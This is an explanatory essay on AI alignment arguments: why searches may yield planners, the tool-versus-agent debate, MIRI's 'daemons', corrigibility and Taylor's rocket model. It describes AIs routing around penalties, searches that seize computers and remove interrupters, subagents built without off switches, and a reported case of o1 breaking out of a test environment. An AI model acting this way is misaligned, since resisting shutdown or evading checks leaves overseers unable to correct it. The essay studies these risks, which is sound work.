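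Whether developers will catch such problems in time depends on their tools and the systems they build. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a similar point with an example about war. The fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a reasonable starting point for guessing about the next one, but it would be absurd to rely on it for the war in Ukraine, because evidence about that war is available. In 2005, a broad comparison with evolution may have been among the best evidence about AI, but researchers can now train systems and observe how they behave in new conditions. This is a strong reason to give evolution less weight, though people must still extrapolate from experiments on present systems to a superintelligence that nobody has tested.

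### Which premises hold for any search

Some of the argument's premises do not depend on biology. Any search that scores behaviour on a limited set of cases does not fully determine the winner's goal. An optimizer that learns the search's criterion has no automatic reason to adopt it, since it will judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. An optimizer that can discover new options may also create situations in which the best action under its own goal differs from the best action under the criterion.

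Human goals diverged from evolution's criterion as far as they did because the genome is small, brains learn afresh in each generation, no ancestor could understand the criterion, and nobody was watching to correct the result. AI training differs on all four points, and the differences do not all favour the developers if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the genome. The comparison with evolution therefore cannot show how likely training is to go wrong or how bad the result would be.

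The evolution comparison cannot show that training will produce an optimizer. Natural selection produced human brains, but it also produced bacteria and oak trees, which do not plan. Anyone who expects a trained AI to plan needs a reason why a powerful search would favour programs that plan.

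## Why would a powerful search find something that pursues goals?

A program that plans can solve many different problems with one mechanism. If a search tests its candidates on sufficiently varied problems, a planner may be the simplest program that passes, even if nobody specified that it should plan. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a practical version of this point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern Branwen quoted in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Bostrom argued that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, because some tasks would change before the programmers finished, and that software that could learn, reason and plan in many fields would be far more useful.

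### One planner for many mazes

Comparing the lengths of programs makes the argument more precise. Suppose a search looks for the shortest program that can get through n numbered mazes. One candidate stores a route for each maze. If each route has 60 steps, and recording one of four directions takes 2 bits per step, each route takes 120 bits. The instructions for looking up routes take another 500 bits in total. A second candidate reads a map of each maze, explores paths from the entrance until one reaches the exit, and follows that path. It stores no routes, so its instructions take 4,000 bits however many mazes there are.

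Length of the table = 500 + 120n bits

Length of the planner = 4,000 bits

These figures are invented, but any table that grows with each maze will eventually become longer than a planner of fixed length. In this example, the table is 20 bits shorter than the planner with 29 mazes and 100 bits longer with 30. With 1,000 mazes, it needs 120,500 bits, about 30 times as many as the planner. The planner can also solve a new maze, for which the table has no entry.

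Keeping one hand on the wall is a simpler way through many mazes, though. In any flat maze with its entrance and exit on the outer edge, this rule leads from one to the other, and a program for it might take 300 bits. The program would beat both the table and the planner without comparing any routes. It can fail if the target is in the middle of the maze, and it will often lose if the score rewards short routes. Variety therefore favours a planner only when no simpler rule covers the same cases.

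Gradient descent adjusts a network with a fixed number of parameters and doesn't measure program length, so the argument applies to it only if the network has too little room to store a separate answer for each maze or if training favours simple solutions. Planning also takes time on each new maze, so a search that penalises slow programs may select the table. Even if the search selects the planner, that program plans only within the maze on its map and has no preferences about the engineers testing it.

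### Predicting and beating agents

A search may also find planners because it trains its candidates on the behaviour of planners. Suppose a system must predict a strong chess player's next move in positions new to both of them. The player chooses moves by thinking several turns ahead. To predict those moves reliably, the system must reach the same results, and the most direct way is to plan similarly. An ideal predictor could do this, since the universal prior includes programs that simulate the player. Playing against such a person favours looking ahead even more, because a good opponent will learn to exploit any fixed list of replies.

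Go provides some evidence on both sides. Gwern pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. He also noted that networks trained only on human games can have serious trouble with a "ladder", a long chain of forced moves. Good players seldom play out a losing ladder, so the networks had seen few examples. A person can follow a ladder by imagining each move in turn. Networks that had learned to look ahead this way should have coped despite having seen few examples, so they had apparently learned to predict strong players without reasoning as those players do.

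Some years after 2016, Gwern added a remark that the danger of planners inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3. OpenAI had trained this language model only to predict text, but it could imitate an agent well. However, a system can imitate an agent without having the agent's goals, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. The modelling argument gives a reason to expect something like planning inside a predictor, but it doesn't explain why that planning would control the predictor's outputs to pursue its own goals.

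### The tool-AI dispute

In 2012 people debated a related question, whether a very capable AI had to be an agent. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute. Its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), partly because he thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

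His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described both kinds of system as having two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action.

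Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive people, because its second step contains no instruction to maximise anything. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. He thought almost all existing software could run this way and that people should expect the same of advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group.

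Yudkowsky replied that "show the user a plan" was an English phrase, and that the difficulty was turning it into a program. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

But this can happen only if the AI chooses its answer by predicting what the patient will do after hearing it. Karnofsky's tool first scores the treatments and then reports the one with the best score, so an effective treatment that sounds frightening would still rank above a useless one that sounds pleasant. Yudkowsky made a better point about the report itself. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. No one could read all of that, so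 a useful report has to leave nearly everything out. If the AI decides what to include by predicting what the user will come to believe, it is again choosing its words for their effects on a person.

Both men mostly discussed software whose steps programmers would design. Karnofsky limited his claim to systems in which programmers could separate the calculation from the action, and he accepted that some routes to advanced AI might rule this out. Search is probably one of those routes. Developers can display a program's answer instead of acting on it, but this doesn't tell them how the program arrived at the answer. It may have scored the treatments as intended, or it may have picked the words most likely to make the patient do something. Karnofsky's distinction is useful for deciding what to connect an AI to, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will produce a tool.

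### Bostrom on searches that plan

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered software that searches for anything that meets a formal criterion of success. He thought the search might return a solution that met the criterion in a way nobody intended, or the software might become dangerous while it was still searching.

For the second case, Bostrom imagined a search sophisticated enough to plan its own work, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. In looking for a plan likely to succeed within the allotted time, it might come up with one that began by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that a tool might only seem safe. If tools needed such powerful internal planning, he thought it would be better to design an agent openly, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determined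 its output.

This danger differs from what writers later called mesa-optimization because the search process itself becomes the agent and pursues the criterion its programmers wrote, without a second optimizer having to appear inside it. It also requires more than a powerful search. A chess program can examine billions of positions without evaluating whether to disable its off switch, because its options are chess moves and its model contains only a board. Bostrom's software must also represent its own computers and the people around them, and treat actions that affect them as possible steps in its search. The search he describes has some of these abilities, since it gathers data and manages its own hardware.

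### Why people might choose agents

Gwern thought that Karnofsky's tools, even if safe, would lose out to agents. His first reason was speed. If a person takes up a fraction h of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a trading program spends half of each decision waiting for human approval, improving the program can at most double its speed, so its owners would gain far more by removing the person.

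People may also begin to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Yudkowsky had made a similar point against Karnofsky in 2012, arguing that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver approving each change, and that most software that people never notice also acts without approval.

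Gwern's second reason was that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip by studying them alone. A robot that tries its best movement so far and then improves on it can make progress. He also offered what he called a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool, since an agent can choose not to act whenever acting would not help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it does little to show which of the two a particular search will find.

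*Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, suggested that a tool AI might even recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan they can carry out with their resources, those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually powerful. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act.

All this concerns what people will build on purpose, but it bears on unintended goals because customers' wishes affect the criterion developers use to choose software. The delivery firm could choose its software by comparing proposed routes with last year's orders. If it instead chose the software that made the most money over a year of running the business, it would favour programs that could deal with drivers, customers and breakdowns. Such programs would need a much broader model of the world, and their outputs would have effects throughout it.

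Gwern's forecast about demand has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites a case in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to repair broken tests. The case is good evidence that a system may take unexpected steps to finish its task, but weaker evidence that the system cares about anything beyond the task.

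### A circuit that became a radio

Writers in this period had few experiments to draw on. One favourite was an evolved circuit, which Soares mentioned in 2015. Bostrom also referred to it, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes how Layzell used a genetic algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. He wanted it to run at 25 kHz without capacitors, the usual timing components. A computer set up each candidate as a real circuit and measured its output for 2 milliseconds.

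Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had failed to get started, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits didn't oscillate stably but had apparently become radios, and the signals they picked up were steady enough during the brief measurement to earn a good score.

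The radios were an unintended solution, but they were not optimizers. Some of Layzell's other circuits oscillated successfully but stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. An optimizer with the goal of oscillating might have looked for another way to do so. The experiment supports Bostrom's first worry about search, but not the idea that search tends to produce planners.

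### Networks that learned how to learn

Two papers from November 2016 came closer. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Both tested the network on "bandit" problems, in which a player has a limited number of pulls on several slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. Pulling a new machine may reveal a better one, but it uses up a pull that could have gone to the best machine so far.

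Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network on 20,000 problems, each of which gave it 100 pulls on two slot machines. At each step, the network received its last choice and the resulting reward. The researchers then froze its parameters and gave it 300 new problems. The network still improved during each problem, because it kept track of the results in its internal activity. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, it lost less reward than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for problems of this kind. When the researchers removed the rewards from its input, it did no better than chance.

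In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tried larger problems. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, their network earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind, earning 438.9 to the index's 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. Real searches often miss the best candidate, as this one did, so a search may not find a planner even if a planner would score best.

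These results show that one learning process can produce another inside a network, and that the second can work differently from the first. They also fit the argument from generality. No fixed choice of machine would do well on thousands of different problems, so training favoured a procedure that could adapt to each one. But the researchers had arranged for this by giving the network a memory, supplying its rewards as input and varying the problems.

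It is harder to tell whether the network planned. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that a later model by Wang and colleagues showed "model-based" behaviour in a standard two-step task, meaning that it behaved as if it used a model of where each first choice would lead. This behaviour suggests planning but cannot confirm that the network compared options internally. The two 2016 papers did not report a conflict of goals either. In the tests, the networks collected payouts, which is what training had rewarded.

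### Bounded services

In January 2019, a few months before the term "mesa-optimizer" appeared, K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which argues at length against treating advanced AI as an agent. He proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a task. Some services would create new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general intelligence could. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

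Translation was one of Drexler's examples of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. A translator may need to know a great deal about the world to choose the right word, but its task ends with the translation. Drexler held that high intelligence does not imply broad goals, and that systems with bounded goals could provide a comprehensive range of services. He also argued, contrary to the usual worry, that strong optimization can constrain a system. If a search selects strongly enough for good translations, a program that uses part of its capacity for its own plans should lose to one that uses all of it for translating.

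That is a good reply to the assumption that more powerful search must produce broader goals. It is weaker where a broad goal helps with the task, as it did for the route planner whose goal of continuing to run made it work hard. An extra goal may also have little effect on the score, and a search can remove the goal only if it lowers the score. Drexler himself wrote that systems driven by reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous, and that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study.

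Drexler was less persuasive about demand. He thought competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, while Gwern expected constant pressure to remove humans from the process. The companies now building agents are doing what Gwern expected, although an agent that books flights may still have a bounded task of the kind Drexler described.

A program can also run a search without having goals about the world. One critic of the word "optimizer" described a program that improves an aircraft wing by testing a huge number of shapes in a fluid simulator. The program optimizes a number inside the simulator. To have goals about real wings, it would need a model of the real world and some way of connecting its goal to things in that model. Even then, it might only produce a good design and have no preference about whether anyone built it.

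The arguments for goal-directed programs give different reasons why a search might find one. A search over varied tasks favours programs that use general methods, and if the tasks involve people, it also favours programs that model people. Customers who pay for results lead developers to select programs for their effects on the world. Together, these arguments give good reason to expect that some searches will produce planners with broad models, especially when developers are trying to build agents. They give much less reason to expect a planner inside a system trained for a narrow task, and they don't establish what goals a planner would have.

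## What did MIRI writers mean by daemons and unfriendly subagents?

MIRI's writers worried that an AI might deliberately build a helper but give it the wrong goals or leave out a safety feature. They also worried that an AI searching hard for a better version of one of its own components might unintentionally produce one with its own goals. Yudkowsky called such a component a daemon. The two problems need different remedies, because an AI can apply a rule about helpers only if it knows it is building one.

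### The Arbital page

In Arbital's short article *Optimization daemons*, Yudkowsky claimed that enough optimization pressure can turn a system into an optimizer or even an intelligence. He wrote that the pressure "crystallizes" the system into a daemon. He wanted the word especially for optimizers that are powerful or misaligned with the system that produced them, but his definition also allowed for weak or well-aligned ones. The archived text is undated, but the LessWrong Wiki's guess of 2016 fits with Taylor's use of the word in a title in February 2017.

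Yudkowsky gave one example besides humans, whom he called daemons of natural selection. In it, an AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) heavily optimizes one of its internal systems, and a daemon suddenly takes it over. The daemon's goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory.

He did not say what that something might be. Suppose the AGI tests many versions of its memory manager and keeps whichever leaves the most RAM free. One version is a daemon that can plan, and its goal is to have as few programs running as possible. During the tests, fewer running programs means more free memory, so this version wins. Later, when it has a chance to stop the programs that make up the rest of the AGI, it does. This can happen even if the programmers gave the AGI exactly the right goals, because free memory was only a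 means to those goals, and the daemon's goal merely went along with free memory.

Natural selection isn't kind, but it produced humans, who care about strangers and animals. Yudkowsky warned against hoping that an AI's daemons would likewise turn out kinder than the AI, and referred to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis shows that kindness isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show how rare kindness would be. A simpler reason to distrust the human example is that humans judge human values by their own standards, and a daemon that wanted few running programs would presumably also consider its goals an improvement.

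### Four ways to keep daemons out

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anything applies optimization pressure:

1. The pressure is knowably and reliably too weak to create daemons.
2. The search covers a space of solutions too restricted to contain any.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating them.
4. The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties.

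The word "wherever" makes this a demanding standard. Suppose an AGI runs 1,000 internal searches, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of producing no daemon. The chance that none of them produces a daemon is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

To rely on weak pressure, developers would need to know how much pressure their search applies and how much it takes to create a daemon. They can estimate the pressure in simple cases. The delivery firm that keeps the best of a million programs applies about 20 bits of selection, since 2^20 is roughly a million. But nobody knows how many bits would produce a daemon, and the number must depend on the candidates, because a million fixed lists of routes contain no planners. Yudkowsky thought the pressure seemed too weak in all the systems of his day, but he didn't think anyone could know that it was. His caution was justified, because in the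 bandit experiments of November 2016, training had already produced a learning procedure inside a network, though not one with rival goals. Developers also tend to improve their systems by searching harder, so a correct judgement that the pressure is too weak would soon be out of date.

Yudkowsky described a restricted space of solutions that would be safe however hard anyone searched it. The space must not be Turing-complete (able to express any program), and it must contain no daemons. The first condition isn't enough by itself, because a chess program that always stops after looking ten moves ahead can't run arbitrary programs but does plan. He suggested that a three-layer, non-recurrent neural network with fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon.

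In such a network, signals pass forward through three layers and never loop back. The network therefore has only a few steps to reach an answer, and it stores nothing from one answer to the next. A planner that works through a move, then the reply, then the next move would soon run out of steps. Yudkowsky did not explain why he chose a trillion, but some limit on size makes sense, because a wide enough network could score thousands of fixed options at once and favour the best.

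His "probably" also doesn't meet his own condition that the space cannot possibly contain a daemon. Meeting it would take a proof about every network of that kind. The proof would also have to cover the whole system that uses the network, because a program that saves the network's outputs and feeds them back in gives it both a loop and a memory. Giving up recurrence would also make networks less capable, since the bandit networks needed it to remember which machines had paid out.

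Relying on the AI's own understanding works only if the AI can already tell reasoning from other kinds of computation and wants to prevent daemons. Yudkowsky wrote of avoiding mechanisms "outside the AI" that reason, but his example concerned an internal system, so the AI would also have to watch its own components. The AI also can't prevent daemons from arising in the search that produced it.

Programmers might try to make the AI's job easier with a rule against some recognisable type of daemon. Yudkowsky noted that such a rule could run into a more general problem he called the nearest unblocked neighbor or nearest unblocked strategy.

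### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When it gets more computing power, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any outcome in which it does so. It then plans to use cocaine instead. The programmers ban every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. After further bans, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign. The programmers forbid that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later, when it has become too capable for them to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

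Suppose the AI values the heroin plan at 90 points, the cocaine plan at 88 and telling jokes at 10. The penalty reduces heroin to −10, so the AI chooses cocaine without trying to defy anyone. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the AI probably valued the banned behaviour highly to begin with. A very similar behaviour is therefore likely to be the runner-up.

Yudkowsky expected this only where the search can move on to a substitute, there are too many substitutes to list, and the programmers cannot define exactly what they want. A tic-tac-toe program banned from playing in the centre cannot get round the ban, because no other square works like the centre, as anyone can check. Tax law is closer to the situation he feared. He observed that when a law forbids a profitable practice, people often adopt one that only just complies.

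If a rule forbids any component that stores an explicit goal and compares plans against it, the search might return a component whose goal is spread across thousands of small tendencies, which does the same work and passes the check. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI should choose among approved kinds of strategy rather than among all those not yet banned. Applied to daemons, this advice again means restricting the space of solutions, and it is difficult to prove that the restricted space contains no daemons.

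Paul Christiano commented on the page that he basically agreed. He thought a system that maximizes something, apart from a few ad hoc exceptions, looked "totally doomed", so reasonable people were unlikely to build one. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced AIs would maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected Christiano to cite "approval agents", which choose actions a person would approve of, as AIs that wouldn't. Yudkowsky bet that even these would turn out to maximize something once someone worked out the design in more detail.

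Christiano's reply is fair about the goals that programmers give an AI, but less reassuring about daemons. An approval agent might still improve its components by search, which would keep whatever scored best.

### Subagents built on purpose

The condition that subagents share all the AI's goals and safety properties fits helpers that the AI builds deliberately. In Yudkowsky's example, the original AI has little impact on the world, optimizes only mildly, works on a limited task and lets people abort it. Its subagents must have all these properties and obey the same shutdown button. Together, the AI and its subagents must also not optimize too hard. If an AI may spend at most £1,000 and creates 20 helpers with the same limit, the group can spend £21,000 without any member exceeding its own limit.

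MIRI had already included a version of this condition in its work on shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for an AI that would cooperate with correction, although a rational agent normally has reasons to resist it. One of their requirements was that the AI create only subagents that also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, an AI could switch itself off when someone pressed the button while a helper it had built continued the work.

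An AI could build such a helper without being defiant. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* considers an agent that pursues its ordinary goal until someone presses the shutdown button. The agent might create child agents with the same goal to help achieve it, and these child agents would then resist shutdown.

Soares and his co-authors studied a possible solution called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being shut down. Let N be its score on the ordinary goal and S its score for shutting down properly:

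Score if nobody presses the button = N

Score if somebody does = S + θ

θ = expected N without a press − expected S with one

If the agent expects 100 points for carrying on and 1 for shutting down, θ is 99. It then expects 100 points either way, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a button press.

But the same compensation gives the agent no reason to include an off switch in a helper it builds. Suppose a helper without a switch would bring the agent's ordinary score to 100, and adding one would use up materials and reduce the score to 99. The agent calculates θ separately for each plan, so it expects 100 points without the switch and 99 with it, however likely the button is to be pressed, and it leaves the switch out. Soares and his co-authors recognised that utility indifference does not discourage an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown.

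Later researchers had mixed results with this requirement. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) divides it into two parts. The agent must not build helpers that people cannot shut down, and any successor must keep the original's shutdown behaviour. The paper proposes an agent with an incentive to protect its reward function. Because that function contains the shutdown behaviour, successors should inherit it. This result depends on several assumptions, including some physical precautions in building the agent. The paper also acknowledges later work in which an agent that provably met every requirement could still do some lobbying "for other reasons".

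*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that systems which learn people's values can fail each of the shutdown requirements if their reward function contains errors. Nayebi (2026) still lists the requirement about subagents, under the name "corrigible progeny". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves out the preservation of safety measures and focuses on whether the agent itself accepts shutdown.

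Even a complete solution would not deal with daemons. Incentives affect what an agent chooses to build, but the AGI in Yudkowsky's example chose a memory manager that had done well in its tests, and never chose to build a program with a goal other than free memory.

### What MIRI's agenda covered

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the research MIRI thought most useful at the time. They warned that a superintelligent system might create subagents and leave its programmers with "only dubious control". They also rejected simple penalties for deception, for much the same reason as in the heroin story. The agent would avoid whatever the programmers had technically defined as deception and keep resisting them in other ways.

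They wrote more about an agent that designs a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds. For example, it might argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But in formal logic, a system that accepts this kind of argument about itself becomes inconsistent, and MIRI had only partial solutions. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's condition on subagents, since an AI that cannot verify a smarter helper cannot be sure that the helper shares all of its goals.

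None of the agenda's six research topics was about optimizers that arise unplanned. Soares and Fallenstein came closest when they cited Bird and Layzell's evolved radio as a warning that a search may exploit resources nobody expected it to use.

### How, how often and how to tell

On his page, Yudkowsky described the unplanned case but not a mechanism for it. He used the metaphors "crystallize" and "erupt" without explaining how a search gets from simple rules to a planner, or how a planner inside one component gains control of the rest. Others later tried to explain part of this. In *old post writing on optimization daemons*, a LessWrong reader recalled a description of a daemon that steers its own training by forcing the search along a narrow path, with high error on both sides. Another reader suggested two posts, "demons in imperfect search" and "tessellating hills", and the first was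 the source of the description.

He gave no probability for a daemon arising either, though elsewhere he estimated a 75 per cent chance that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization pressure. Christiano treated the matter as an open empirical question. He thought the difficulty of making systems behave well in the worst case, combined with an "unlucky empirical situation", might make it impossible to align AI built with existing methods, and he linked the quoted phrase to the daemons page.

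Yudkowsky also did not propose a test for whether a component contains a daemon. Watching the memory manager run would not be enough to tell, for the same reason that tests on last year's orders could not show what the delivery firm's route planner was optimizing for.

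## Would a perfectly rational agent have daemons?

Jessica Taylor asked whether daemons are a defect of badly designed AIs or something that even an ideal reasoner would have. If an ideal reasoner would have none, developers might learn from a better theory of reasoning how to get rid of them. Taylor gave one answer in February 2017 and partly withdrew it in a second answer that month.

### The rocket to Neptune

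On 11 February, Taylor posted *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, in which she imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have a reason to supply one that works, because a working rocket is useful for many goals, including theirs. But they might also fill it with robots that pursue alien values. Taylor said she was mostly restating points Christiano had made.

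The agent might ask the aliens anyway if it expected them to be better engineers. Taylor thought people with powerful enough computers could face a similar temptation, because their easiest way to solve mathematical problems might be to run an AGI that did not share their values. Still, she found it odd that the agent would design better rockets by simulating aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly, since the aliens' thinking is part of the agent's own computation.

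She built a small mathematical model to find out. The letters and scores in the version below are illustrative. The "host" is the agent that runs the simulation. A rocket design is a string z of 0s and 1s. A hash function h scrambles z into another string, its hash, so thoroughly that the only practical way to find a z with a particular kind of hash is to try strings one by one.

S(z) = 1 if h(z) begins with 100 zeros, and 0 otherwise

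T(z) = the first bit of z

Host's score = 10 × S(z) − T(z)

Aliens' score = S(z) × T(z)

S stands for success, so a rocket reaches Neptune only if its hash begins with 100 zeros. T stands for treachery, so a design that begins with 1 serves the aliens. As in Taylor's model, the host dislikes treachery but cares more about reaching Neptune.

About one string in 2^100 passes the test. A host that tried a billion strings a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to find one, although it can check any given string almost instantly. But the aliens already know two strings that pass, an honest one that begins with 0 and a treacherous one that begins with 1.

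The aliens send the treacherous string. The host computes the hash and sees 100 zeros. Using this design scores 10 − 1 = 9 points, while a guess of its own will almost certainly score 0, so it builds the aliens' rocket. The host can read the first bit for itself, so the aliens have not fooled it. But it can't repair the design by changing that bit to 0, because the new string would have a completely different hash and would almost certainly fail.

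Taylor assumed that both sides use causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best consequences and to treat whatever the act does not cause as fixed. The message is already fixed by the time the host chooses. A host that could commit beforehand to rejecting every string that begins with 1 might do better, but only if the aliens would rather send an honest rocket than none.

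If the host also knew the two strings, it would ignore the message, build the honest rocket and score 10. The aliens can manipulate the host only because they know a logical fact (a truth that calculation alone could establish) that it does not. Taylor thought this was a strange assumption about an ideal agent, because the host is simulating the aliens and so should in principle be able to learn every logical fact they know. Christiano later credited her, in *Open question*, with exploring a similar intuition about whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon.

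### The cost of learning what a subagent knows

Taylor did not claim that existing designs met this ideal. She gave the example of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It works like a market in which many simple programs, called traders, bet on the claims. A trader may in effect have the result of a computation before the inductor as a whole does, and at first the inductor can use that result only by observing the trades, which play the same part as the aliens' message.

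Taylor suggested that someone might design an algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no part has information that the whole lacks. She thought this could prove impossible mainly if the most efficient way to answer some questions were to simulate agents with different values, and there were no way to use their thoughts directly. She wrote that this would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, because an agent would have to rely on minds with other goals to reason as well as possible.

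A commenter argued that an agent might need about 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n exactly, while an algorithm that it only partly understands comes close in about n^2 steps, with a small bias in an unknown direction. For n = 100 and a billion steps a second, the exact method takes about 40 trillion years and the fast algorithm takes a hundred-thousandth of a second. The agent would have to use the fast algorithm, and it might be sensible to treat that algorithm as a hostile agent with knowledge of its own.

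One reply doubted that such an algorithm could know things its user did not. It argued that the user must have some reason to believe the algorithm is a good approximation, and that this reason might also be enough to learn the facts the algorithm relies on. A further comment accepted this but pointed out that learning those facts might take an equally unreasonable amount of time. It compared the difficulty to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

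The comparison was only an intuition, and the rocket model shows why the answer is not obvious. The two strings that the host needs already exist somewhere in the simulated aliens' memories, so it only has to find and decode them, not repeat the search that would take 40 trillion years. That could be easy if the aliens keep the strings in a labelled file, or hopeless if their knowledge is spread through billions of simulated brain cells. The difference would matter to an AI, though not to an ideal agent with unlimited time.

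### Why an efficient agent would need an immune system

Taylor had revised her view by 23 February. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she still thought that an idealised agent could sometimes learn everything its subagents knew, but she gave three reasons for no longer expecting this in general.

The first is that gathering all logical knowledge in one place is hard, so an efficient agent would probably spread it among many parts. For instance, it might train simple neural networks for some subtasks, and those networks might be misaligned subagents.

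Her second reason was faulty hardware. An agent can protect a subagent's goals with error-correcting codes, but these use resources. Suppose the agent stores each bit of a goal three times and uses the majority value, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping. The chance of misreading the bit falls to about three in a million, but the goal takes three times as much memory. More copies would reduce the risk further but never eliminate it.

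Even on perfect hardware, the agent might save time by using approximate methods. Taylor's example was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates probabilities by drawing random samples and sometimes returns a wrong answer. If an agent uses such a method to choose its subagents' goals, some subagents will get the wrong goals.

Only the neural networks resemble the daemons in Yudkowsky's article, which arise because a search selects them. In the other two cases, the agent builds a subagent deliberately but makes a mistake in giving it a goal. A random mistake seems more likely to produce a subagent that does nothing useful than one that schemes. It would produce a capable opponent mainly if the subagent stored its goal separately from its ability to plan, so that an error could change the goal without damaging that ability.

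Taylor pictured the agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with narrower goals below it, and their own subagents below them. A goal can become corrupted at each step down. If every agent has ten subagents, the seventh level below the top has ten million, so an error rate of one in a million would still leave about ten of them with the wrong goals. Taylor concluded that a maximally efficient agent would have some daemons and would use part of its resources to control them, as an animal uses energy on its immune system.

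### Whales with cancer

Taylor suspected that at least some protection against daemons would not make an agent less competitive. If daemons take over an AI, they are running a complicated system of their own, so they also need protection, or other daemons will take over from them. Unless these takeovers continue forever, they end with an agent that has effective protection. She acknowledged that the argument was not very formal.

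Her analogy was cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it cannot then gather food, and to live as whales do it would need defences against cancers of its own. Any animal that lives this way has to spend resources on such defences, so cancer puts whales at no particular disadvantage against rivals that want different things but get them by the same means.

This is reassuring about whales in general, but it does little to help a whale that has cancer. Similarly, Taylor's argument suggests that agents with good defences will outlast agents without them, but developers cannot use it to tell whether their own AI will keep its goals. If daemons take over and the process ends with a well-defended agent, that agent may have the daemons' goals and be very good at protecting them.

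### An agent that ignores its own hardware

Taylor thought daemons would be a more serious problem for agents with what she called platonic goals, which concern only a logical world. For example, developers might tell an AI to maximise its score inside an idealised computer that exists only as a mathematical description. Such a goal can look safe because it isn't directly about anything physical.

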